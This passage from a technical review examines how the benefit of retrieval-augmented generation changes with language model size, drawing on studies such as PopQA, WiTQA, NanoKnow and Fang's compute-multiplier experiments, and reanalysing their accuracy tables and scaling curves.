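Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. On Natural Questions, human annotators with the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions were not simply harder.

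Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which were about 30% of the training data, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

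Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a closed-book model would have to be to learn rare facts. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). They extended the line and concluded that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match humans or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives 10^15 instead, and they note that the required size varies between models and tests.

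Neither number is a reliable forecast. The BLOOM models cover a 300-fold range of sizes, and reaching 10^18 parameters means extending the line by a factor of nearly 6 million. If accuracy follows an S-curve and rare facts are near the bottom of it, the slope will get steeper as models grow, and a straight line will overestimate the size needed. Extending the line also assumes that the training recipe stays fixed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the later study of frontier models, found that they had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, although as far as anyone knows they have far fewer than 10^15 parameters.

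Retrieval supplies rare facts much more efficiently than extra parameters do. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters the top three Wikipedia paragraphs found by BM25, a word-matching retriever. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts. BM25 found answers to common questions somewhat more easily, so it shared the models' bias toward common facts, though more weakly.

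When the prompt contained the correct Wikipedia passage instead, the pattern reversed, and the models did better on questions about rare subjects than on questions about common ones, as humans had. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this may be because questions about rare subjects tend to be simple and the articles about them are shorter.

### Popularity, size and when to skip retrieval

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, on PopQA and compared their accuracy by the popularity of each question's subject. Larger models did much better on subjects with more than about 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, but accuracy on less popular subjects hardly changed with size. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for GPT-3.

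This seems to conflict with Kandpal's straight line, which showed steady gains on rare facts, but the two studies define "rare" differently. A Natural Questions item with fewer than 100 relevant documents may still concern a famous person, whereas the least popular PopQA questions concern subjects that few people look up. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) supports this explanation, since it found that larger models recall common kinds of fact about obscure subjects but do poorly on rare combinations of subject and relationship. Guessing also raises the small models' scores on PopQA, which makes the gains from model size look smaller than they are.

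Retrieval narrowed the accuracy differences between model sizes. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters and one paragraph from the Contriever retriever scored higher than GPT-3 without retrieval, which got about 35%. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 25% without retrieval. If the 2.7-billion model scored no higher than that without retrieval, then retrieval added at least 10 points to its score, compared with 7 for GPT-3.

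GPT-3 gained less because retrieval helped it mainly on questions about less popular subjects. On popular ones, retrieval made little difference and sometimes reduced its accuracy. Many of the errors involved mixed-up names. GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but answered "Noel Black" after the retriever returned an article about a director of that name. It also correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter until it received a passage about a mathematician of the same name.

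The accuracy gain from retrieval can therefore stay large for obscure subjects at every model size, while it disappears for famous ones as models grow. How quickly the overall gain shrinks depends on the mix of questions, and a test with many questions about famous subjects will make retrieval look unnecessary at a smaller model size.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* also tested a system meant to skip unnecessary searches. The system had a popularity threshold for each of PopQA's 16 relationships. It used retrieval when the subject's popularity fell below the threshold and the model's own answer otherwise. The researchers chose the thresholds on three quarters of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

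The best version raised GPT-3 to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects (a technique called GenRead), and it used Contriever to retrieve text for the rest. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 used retrieval for only 40% of questions. The 20-billion-parameter model skipped retrieval for more than a fifth of questions, while the small models used it for almost all of them. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little from the thresholds because they could answer few questions reliably from memory.

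Skipping retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half compared with retrieving every time, though by only 15% on EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects. The thresholds recover some of the accuracy that large models lose to distracting text, so open-book accuracy should rise faster with size than it does when the system always retrieves. A scaling curve measured with forced retrieval may therefore be too flat to describe a system that can skip retrieval.

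### A widening gap on forecasting questions

The clearest case of a gap that grew with model size comes from questions about future events. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions about subjects such as elections, the economy and technology from public forecasting tournaments. The test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The models came from T5, a Google family whose training data ended before 2020, so they could not have memorised the outcomes.

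Zou and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on earlier questions in two ways. One version received only the question, and the second also received ten news articles from before the question closed or resolved. The second version encoded each article separately and combined the encodings to produce a forecast. The overall score adds accuracy on true/false and multiple-choice questions, subtracts the average error on numerical ones, and divides the result by two.

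A year later, Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, used the same T5 models and improved the articles. GPT-3 rated 50 candidate articles for relevance, the system favoured more recent ones, and GPT-3 summarised the ten it selected. The last two columns apply Zou's scoring formula to their results:

| T5 parameters | No articles | Ten articles | Gap | Ten selected and summarised articles | Gap |
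|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 32.4 | 33.5 | 1.1 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 billion | 33.7 | 37.4 | 3.7 | 45.7 | 12.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 32.5 | 40.6 | 8.1 | 46.1 | 13.6 |

In Zou's experiment, the gap grew from 1 point to 8 as model size increased. Closed-book scores hardly changed with size, so the larger models did not narrow the gap by answering more questions from memory. Zou and colleagues inferred that the larger models had learned to extract more from the articles, which corresponds to a rising use rate.

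The trend looks a little less regular in the separate scores. The gap in true/false accuracy rose from 0.7 to 4.1 to 5.4 points, but the multiple-choice gap went from 5.6 to 3.3 to 9.0. The test had only 176 multiple-choice questions, so each one changes that accuracy by more than half a point. Nearly half of the overall increase in the gap came from the numerical questions, on which the articles made the smallest model worse and the largest one better.

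In Yan's experiment, the smallest model scored within 1 point of the largest when given better articles, and the gap was nearly the same at all three sizes. In an earlier step of the experiment, relevance ratings and summaries alone raised the smallest model's multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 42.1%. The larger T5 models apparently did better in 2022 because they were better at finding the useful sentences among ten long articles, an ability that mattered much less once another model had found those sentences for them.

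That other model was GPT-3, which is far larger than any of the T5 models, so describing the whole system as having 0.2 billion parameters is misleading. The same problem arises whenever a large model selects or rewrites the text for a small one, and plotting accuracy against only the answering model's size will make size look unimportant. Still, Yan and colleagues show that changing the retrieval system can remove most of a size trend without changing the models' size.

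### What else changes with size

The T5 gap widened between 0.2 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the Llama gap narrowed between 7 and 65 billion. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Less LLM, More Documents* that mid-sized models gain most from a larger datastore, while tiny and very large models gain less. These results could fit one curve that rises at small sizes and falls at large ones, but we can't tell from comparisons of existing models whether size is responsible, because other things change along with it.

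Training data is one of them. Each Gopher model trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 43 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1 for the largest. Chinchilla's ratio is about 20, so the largest Gopher model's closed-book score probably understates what 280 billion parameters can store. The models with 1 billion parameters or fewer also had room for only 1,024 tokens of input, half as many as the two largest, and the prompt had to hold 15 examples with their evidence.

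Comparisons across model families are worse at isolating the effect of size. In the PopQA results, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 differ in training data as well as size, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training data. Kandpal and colleagues put their GPT-3 results in an appendix because they were unsure of the models' data, exact sizes and fine-tuning.

Then there is the prompt. In the PopQA experiments, the GPT-Neo models received 15 worked examples and GPT-3 received none, because the examples would have cost more than $3,000. The effect of such a choice can be large, as the results of Lin and colleagues for the original Llama 65B demonstrate:

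| | No examples: closed-book | No examples: open-book | Five examples: closed-book | Five examples: open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.2 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 74.9 |
| HotpotQA | 12.5 | 32.0 | 22.6 | 41.1 |
| MMLU | 51.2 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Average of ten tasks | 22.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 52.7 |

Adding five examples to the prompt cut the average gap from 20 points to 8. HotpotQA was the exception, with a gap of about 19 points with or without the examples. On Natural Questions, closed-book accuracy rose sixfold, although the model's parameters and stored facts had not changed. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so a model could lose points for giving a correct answer in a full sentence. Examples show the model the expected format, and retrieved text may do some of that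 too.

If small models depend on examples more than large ones do, a comparison without examples will exaggerate how much retrieval helps small models. A comparison can also exaggerate how much retrieval helps large models. GenRead, which uses no retrieved text, clearly improved GPT-3's score on PopQA but did little for smaller models. GPT-3's ordinary closed-book score therefore underestimated what it could recall, and a better prompt might have produced part of its apparent gain from retrieval.

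Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the models themselves and varying size and data separately. Singh and colleagues did this and found that retrieval improved accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained models. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and Lin's smallest had 7 billion, so the benefit of retrieval may grow with model size up to some point and then shrink. The results may instead differ because the two studies used different training recipes.

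## Tests in which the right passage is supplied

When retrieval doesn't help, an ordinary comparison doesn't show whether the retriever or the model was at fault. Researchers can find out by supplying an oracle passage, one chosen because it contains the answer. This sets the hit rate to 100%, so the gap formula becomes (1 − K)u − Kd, where only closed-book accuracy K, the use rate u and the distraction loss d can still change with model size.

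Results vary widely when models are given the right passage. In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had missed without a passage. In another, a model with 60 million parameters correctly answered 78.1% of all questions. Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the passages and how developers had trained the models.

### Use rate and distraction loss by size

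The low figure comes from Pandey, who tested five models, from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, split into 500,000 pieces of 100 words. A program searched this sample for a passage containing the answer word for word and found one for 756 of the questions. Pandey tested Llama only in a smaller test with ordinary retrieval.

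For the other four models, the results were:

| | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known closed-book | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown questions answered, ordinary retrieval | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions answered, oracle passage (use rate) | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known answers kept, ordinary retrieval | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known answers kept, oracle passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
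| Net effect of ordinary retrieval, in points | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Net effect of oracle passages, in points | −1.3 | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

Out of 1,000 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model would answer 185 correctly without retrieval and miss 815. With ordinary retrieval, it would gain 65 answers (8.0% of the 815) and lose 95 (51.2% of the 185), a net loss of 3 percentage points. With oracle passages, it would gain 119 answers and lose 77, a net gain of 4.2 percentage points.

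The same calculation gives gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points for the next two smaller models, so the oracle gap hardly changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models used the passage more often and kept more of the answers they got right without it, but they also had more of those answers to lose. The smallest model had only 11 such answers and lost them all.

Pandey describes the use rate as rising roughly log-linearly and suggests that a rate above 50% may require more than 7 billion parameters. The slope is too shallow for a useful forecast. Extending the line through the results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters would put 50% at about 10^15 parameters. But the largest Gopher model must have had a use rate of at least 48% to reach the 61.7% that Lazaridou's group measured with correct passages.

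### A tiny model that used the passages well

*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* introduced WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions about single facts from Wikipedia, each with a supporting passage. The researchers tested ten models, ranging in size from Google's Flan-T5-small, with 60 million parameters, to GPT-4. Every model did better when given the supporting passages, and Flan-T5-small reached 78.1% accuracy.

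That figure is accuracy on all questions, while the use rate covers only questions whose answers the model didn't already know. This can't explain much of the difference from Pandey's result. Even if Flan-T5-small had already known 20% of the answers and still answered all of those questions correctly, its use rate on the rest would have been 73%.

Flan-T5-small's mistakes often came from failing to work out who did what. One passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley. When asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered "Mary White". The researchers observed that small models tend to pick a name that appears in the passage near words from the question.

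With real retrievers, each supplying one passage, small and medium models gained up to 49.2%. Llama 2 and the GPT models gained less and sometimes did worse than without retrieval. GPT-3.5 correctly named Yale as George H. W. Bush's university when given no passage, but answered "Texas A&M University" when given one about his presidential library there. The GPT models also often replied that the context did not provide the information. Since oracle passages helped the large models too, the researchers attributed these losses mainly to retrieval errors.

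### Models with known training data

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used the nanochat models, a family of small open models designed by Andrej Karpathy. They were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so anyone can inspect their training data. For each question, Gu and colleagues searched 97 million of these pages for the answer's wording. A language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. About 66% of the 3,610 items from Natural Questions passed.

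They tested eight versions of nanochat in three sizes, with and without about 200 words from a training page containing the answer. The table averages the versions of each size on Natural Questions, using accuracy as judged by another language model:

| Parameters | Closed-book | With passage | Gap, in points | Average multiplier | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.99 |
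| 1.9 billion | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.9 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.7 | 1.9 | 0.66 |

Gu and colleagues concluded from the falling multiplier that smaller models benefit more from retrieved text. But the smallest models gained few points. Their scores more than doubled, yet they still answered only about 2% of the questions. The gap rose sharply to 26 points as model size increased, then fell by about 1 point, which is no larger than the difference between the two versions with 1.9 billion parameters. The error ratio kept falling with size, though very little among the largest models.

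The same pattern appears on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with questions about Wikipedia passages. The SQuAD gaps with FineWeb-Edu text were about 1, 37 and 36 points.

What a model learned in training may also affect how well it reads. Given the original SQuAD passages, the versions with 2.2 billion parameters correctly answered 77% of the questions whose answers were in their training data and 72% of the others. The first group may simply be easier, but if knowledge does help with reading, the use rate will tend to rise with closed-book accuracy.

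One of the versions with 1.9 billion parameters was also tested with distracting passages. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 49.2% with the answer passage alone. Adding one irrelevant but similar passage after it cut this to 44.7%, and adding four cut it to 37.8%. With only an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell from 22.6% closed-book to 19.4%. These losses are much smaller than those Pandey found in models of similar size, although they are net changes, so some answers may have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

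### Why the use rates differ so much

The choice of passage probably explains the most. For WiTQA, a program scored how well each Wikipedia passage supported the fact and picked the best one. GPT-3.5 then had to answer the question from that passage, and questions that failed this or other checks were sent back to be rewritten. The passages also averaged only 214 characters, so each contained few names to choose from.

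Pandey's program accepted any passage that contained the answer's wording. A 2% sample of Wikipedia will rarely include the article a question is about, yet the program found a match for 76% of the questions, so many of the passages probably mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. For example, if a question asked which country Jutland is in, a passage about Danish football would match if it contained the word "Denmark".

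The neural retriever's top 20 passages included the answer's wording for 38% of the Natural Questions items and 31% of the HotpotQA items, or about 344 questions in all. (Pandey's overall figure of 22.9% is lower, evidently because it averages in PopQA, where the rate was zero.) So for more than half of the 756 questions, none of the passages with the answer's wording ranked in the top 20.

Irrelevant passages would also explain why, in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, oracle passages damaged known answers about as much as ordinary ones did. Pandey concluded instead that the mere presence of text causes the damage. Of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage and 24% were refusals. Pandey counts both as failures to use the text, but refusing is reasonable if the passage doesn't answer the question.

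Gu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of passage matters even when every passage contains the answer. On the same SQuAD questions, the versions of nanochat with 2.2 billion parameters scored 58% with text from FineWeb-Edu and 77% with the original passages. Pandey found that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed accuracy by at most 1 point, but that check would miss the effect of unhelpful passages if they made up far more than 15% of the total. None of these studies repeats Pandey's test with verified passages, so it is unknown how much of the difference such passages would remove.

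Scoring explains a smaller part of the gap. Pandey required an exact match, while WiTQA accepted any response that contained the answer. Pandey estimates that accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Leaving out refusals as well would raise it to roughly 26%, still far below 78%. Strict scoring may also exaggerate the distraction loss, because a model could give a short answer from memory but a full sentence when it has a passage. This is conjecture, since the estimate covers only unknown questions.

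Compression of the weights is an unlikely cause. Pandey stored the Qwen2.5 models' weights in 4 bits each to save memory. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three sizes of Qwen2.5 in 4- or 5-bit versions, using 500 questions in Russian with reference documents supplied. The models scored 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores include questions the models could perhaps have answered without the documents, and a fifth of the questions were yes/no items, where guessing helps. Even so, the scores are hard to explain if 4-bit models can't use supplied text. Pandey's check with uncompressed Llama 3.1 is less informative because it did not include oracle passages. Ordinary retrieval lowered that model's accuracy from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%.

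In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) also report a much higher figure for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 51.4% exact match on Natural Questions with a passage supplied. However, their results for small models depend heavily on the form of the answer. Phi-1.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored zero on the same test, and they attribute such scores to strict scoring and to models not following the required format.

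The difference between single-fact and multi-step questions can't explain Pandey's result either. The 7-billion-parameter model had a higher use rate on HotpotQA (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%). Pandey suggests that answers to multi-step questions may be easier to spot in a passage. But a passage can contain the answer without containing all the facts that lead to it, so this experiment didn't fully test multi-step reading.

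Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, is a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolates it. Google trained Flan-T5 on a large set of tasks that included reading comprehension. The 60-million-parameter version did far better on WiTQA than the 561-million-parameter nanochat did on SQuAD, where the best of three nanochat versions got only 8% right with the original passage. The tests differ, but size clearly can't account for that result. Pandey's models had instruction tuning too, so the choice of tuning tasks is presumably what matters. Changing the prompt made little difference. When Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that it could ignore unhelpful text, its accuracy with ordinary retrieval rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, still below the 19.5% it scored without retrieval.

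### Does use keep improving with size?

The use rate depends on the test, but in most of these studies, larger models within a family use the supplied text better. The improvement can continue well beyond 7 billion parameters when an answer requires several passages.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four passages. They measured F1, which scores the overlap in words between the response and the correct answer. Without passages, none of the six models scored above 0.05, so almost everything they achieved with the passages came from reading. When they received only the passages they needed, the scores were:

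| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 7B | 0.25 | 72B | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.19 | 70B | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.50 | 27B | 0.52 |

The gap more than doubled with size in two of the families. The formula predicts this when closed-book accuracy stays near zero and the use rate rises. Gemma 2 gained almost nothing from tripling in size, because its smaller model already used the passage better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. F1 penalises extra words, so some of these differences may be due to answer style.

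Baturova and colleagues also found that scores depended on both size and training. Qwen3 models scored 0.58 with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.69 with 4 billion and 0.72 with 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the older Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion scored only 0.32. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5-mini scored 0.73 with the documents and 0.47 without them. GPT-5-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 were also two of the three models that graded the answers, so the highest scores may be slightly inflated.

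Ning and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary retrieval and estimated how often each used an available answer. The estimate did not rise steadily with model size. On Natural Questions, it peaked near 42% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The use rate was calculated by dividing the share of closed-book misses that each model then got right by the hit rate on all questions. The hit rate on the missed questions was probably lower, as with GPT-3 on PopQA, so this calculation understates the use rate, probably most for the largest model, whose missed questions are the hardest. The true use rate may stay flat or rise with model size. Either way, a figure of about 42% at 1.7 billion parameters, with strict scoring and ordinary retrieval, makes Pandey's 10% at 1.5 billion look too low as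 a general estimate.

### Training small models to use retrieved text

Pandey recommends training small models specifically to read retrieved passages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues had already tried this at the French company Pleias (*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, 2025). They further trained two small models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, on 3.1 million artificial examples.

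Each example started with an excerpt from a public document, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote a question that the excerpt could answer. A word-matching search then found other excerpts on similar subjects, and another version of Gemma wrote out the reasoning and an answer with quotations from the sources. The number of sources varied, and their order was shuffled in half of the examples. About 5% of the examples had an unrelated question swapped in so that the models would learn to decline when the sources didn't help.

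Langlais and colleagues report that both models matched the best models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, with ten paragraphs supplied for each question. They also report that the 350-million-parameter model was wholly or partly right on 407 of the 864 questions that Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both got wrong. SmolLM2, which is about the same size, answered nothing correctly with passages in Pandey's test. The result from Langlais and colleagues is strong evidence against Pandey's suggestion that retrieval does not work at all below about a billion parameters.

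The comparison favours the Pleias models in some ways. The larger models had no equivalent training, and a version of Gemma 3 both helped write the training examples and graded the answers. The Pleias models also had some faults after training. For example, when asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife is and given sources that never mention her, they still tended to recount the chess player's biography.

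*Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) found that training on reasoning examples written by a much larger model helped small models more than a large one. The models had to identify a medical condition with the help of retrieved text. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained mainly from its existing ability to interpret the text. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved greatly because the training gave them an ability they had lacked. After training, the smallest performed about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training.

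Training can also improve one aspect of reading while worsening another. Subramanian and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding it when its wording overlapped with the correct answer. In a test with ordinary retrieval, its score for keeping to the sources rose from 0.64 to 0.68, but its correctness fell from 0.64 to 0.54, and its average over four criteria also fell. When passages were supplied, its score rose from 35.7% to 48.3% on Natural Questions but fell from 12.8% to 7.6% on a multi-step test.

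If this kind of training mainly helps small models, it will make open-book accuracy depend less on size. But *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to search while they reasoned, found that the larger model gained more. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 by an average of 41% over the comparison methods at 7 billion parameters, but by only 20% at 3 billion. Across seven question sets, the best trained 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.1% and the best 3-billion version averaged 32.5%. The models had to learn what to search for as well as how to use the results, so the larger one's advantage may have come from better searches rather than better reading.

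## Retrieval as a multiplier on training compute

Fang and colleagues avoided most of the problems of comparing existing models by training five of their own with the same recipe. They also measured the benefit of retrieval differently, as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without retrieval.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already used this unit, which they called the compute-equivalent gain, to compare ways of improving a finished model. One of these was RETRO, a design with extra layers for reading retrieved text. They estimated from RETRO's published results that it had multipliers of 8 to 43 for predicting the next word in two text collections, and almost no benefit on two other tests. They warned that a multiplier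 of 5 on one benchmark is worth less than five times the training compute, because extra training tends to improve a model at everything. They left open how such multipliers change with scale, and Fang's experiment provides direct evidence on that question.

### Five models that search their own training data

Fang's models had 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used 130 times as much compute as the smallest. The training text came from 13 collections totaling about 1.2 trillion tokens. Most of it was filtered web pages, and the rest included Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematics. The same collections served as the datastore. If retrieval from them raises a model's score, training must have left some of their useful information unused.

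The smaller models had not trained on all of this text, though. The largest model trained on 88% of DCLM, the main web collection, and went through Wikipedia 3.6 times. With the same mix of sources, the smallest model trained on about 8% of DCLM and a third of Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with smaller datastores, randomly sampling from the collections as much text as each model had trained on. For the smallest model, they also tried the exact text it had trained on.

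The smallest model scored 48.7% on MMLU without retrieval, 60.6% with the full datastore and 58.6% when retrieving only from its own training text. About five sixths of the gain came from text the model had already seen, within the range Singh and colleagues found for models of up to 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, the full and size-matched datastores gave similar results overall, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

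### How to read a multiplier off a curve

The multipliers depend on the S-curve given earlier, which Fang and colleagues fitted to the five closed-book MMLU scores. Solving its formula for compute gives the amount a closed-book model would need to reach an accuracy Q:

C = 2.48 × 10^22 × 10^x, where x = ln((Q − 0.25) / (0.9407 − Q)) / 0.7968

For the smallest model with retrieval, Q is 0.6063, so x is 0.080 and C is 2.98 × 10^22 operations. The model actually used 5.64 × 10^21 operations. Dividing C by this number gives a multiplier of 5.28.

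The table has the results for all five models with the full datastore. The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures in Fang's paper but do not appear there.

| Parameters | Training compute | Closed-book | Open-book | Fang's multiplier | Gap, in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.28 | 11.9 | 0.768 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.17 | 9.2 | 0.768 |
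| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.74 | 7.9 | 0.767 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.23 | 6.7 | 0.769 |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.88 | 5.5 | 0.766 |

The average multiplier is 4.86. Fang and colleagues concluded that retrieval becomes more effective with scale at first, then less effective. They took the initial rise as a sign that retrieval works better with a better model.

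### Does the benefit shrink with scale?

The accuracy gain from retrieval, measured in percentage points, fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. But retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every size. The gain shrank because the largest model had fewer than half as many errors as the smallest.

A constant error ratio means that open-book accuracy is a linear function of closed-book accuracy K:

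open-book accuracy ≈ 0.23 + 0.77K

Accuracy still rises with compute, but about a quarter less steeply, as the gap formula predicts in this case. If the questions that a large model still misses are harder, the larger models probably got better at using the retrieved text, which kept the ratio constant.

The error ratio counts every miss as an error that retrieval could have fixed. If we accept Fang's ceiling of 94.07% and count only the gap between a model's accuracy and that ceiling as avoidable, retrieval removed 26% of the avoidable errors for the smallest model and 31% for the largest, so by this measure its benefit grew slightly with model size.

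The multipliers are less certain than they appear in the table, because Fang and colleagues took the open-book compute from the curve and the closed-book compute from the actual training run. Each multiplier therefore includes the effect of any gap between the model's closed-book score and the curve. The smallest model scored 2.1 points below the curve, the next one 2.3 points above it, and the largest 1.4 points below. Without any retrieval, this method would give the largest model a multiplier of 0.73 and the 12.6-billion-parameter model a multiplier of 1.46.

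One solution is to read both scores from the curve. Another is to avoid the S-curve by drawing straight lines between neighbouring closed-book scores. We can also replace it with the lopsided S-curve from Krajewski and colleagues, whose basic form has a ceiling of 100%. Applied to Fang's numbers, these methods give:

| Method | 6.4B | 12.6B | 23.3B | 36.8B | 77.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang's published multipliers | 5.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
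| Both scores read from Fang's curve | 7.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Straight lines between closed-book scores | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Krajewski's formula, actual compute | 5.1 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Reading both scores from the curve removes the initial rise, and the multiplier levels off at about 4. There is a good case for this method, because whatever made a particular model better or worse than the curve probably affected its score with retrieval too, so the deviation largely cancels out. Fang and colleagues used the same method when they tested a public Llama model, whose training compute did not fit their curve.

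The smallest model's high value of 7.8 is partly due to text in the datastore that it was not trained on. When the datastore contains only the model's own training text, the value falls to 5.6, and the decline from the smallest model to the largest is much less steep.

The straight-line method gives no steady decline. For the two largest models, it extends the last line past the data, so it underestimates the compute they would need if accuracy keeps flattening out. The closed-book scores seem to bend more sharply than Fang's curve, since they fall below it at both ends and above it in the middle. If so, the curve underestimates the compute a model would need to get past 80%, and 2.9 is too low for the largest model.

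The multiplier was probably somewhat lower for the largest model than for the mid-sized models, but the drop from 4.2 to 2.9 depends heavily on one closed-book score. Fang and colleagues report only one model at each compute budget, so we cannot tell how much a second training run would have differed.

The ceiling is also an assumption. Fang and colleagues set it at 94.07%, the average share of sound questions across the exam's 57 subjects in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). For that paper, experts checked 100 questions from each subject and found faults in 57% of the virology questions and in none of those from nine other subjects. Weighting each subject by its number of questions lowers the average to 93.51%.

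Neither figure is a strict limit, because many of the faults were unclear wording, and a model can still choose the listed answer to an unclear question. Gema and colleagues found that, in professional law and formal logic, models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, which they thought might be evidence of memorisation. The shape of the curve is also a choice. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that a power law in the log-odds of a correct answer behaves much like an S-curve on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Such choices matter little within the range of the data, but the largest model's multiplier has to be estimated beyond that range.

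### Which subjects gain most

Fang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of MMLU's four subject groups. "Other" includes medicine and business. The error figures in the last column again follow from their accuracies:

| Subject group | Average multiplier | Gap, smallest model | Gap, largest model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 6.2 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 22–23% |
| Humanities | 2.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 14–17% |
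| Social sciences | 3.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 24–28% |
| Other | 9.3 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 29–31% |

The share of errors that retrieval removes is also nearly constant across model sizes within each subject group, so the overall figure of 23% is not an artifact of averaging across groups. The share rises slightly with size in the social sciences and falls slightly in the humanities.

Retrieval helped more in science and mathematics than in the humanities on all these measures. This surprised Fang and colleagues, who had expected it to help most with recall. They suggest that models may learn technical knowledge less easily during training, and that the extra text may let the model do more processing as well as give it more facts.

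STEM has a higher multiplier than the social sciences, even though retrieval removed a larger share of the errors in the social sciences. This is because closed-book accuracy in STEM rises more slowly with compute, so the same improvement takes more training compute. A high multiplier can therefore reflect large gains from retrieval or small gains from training.

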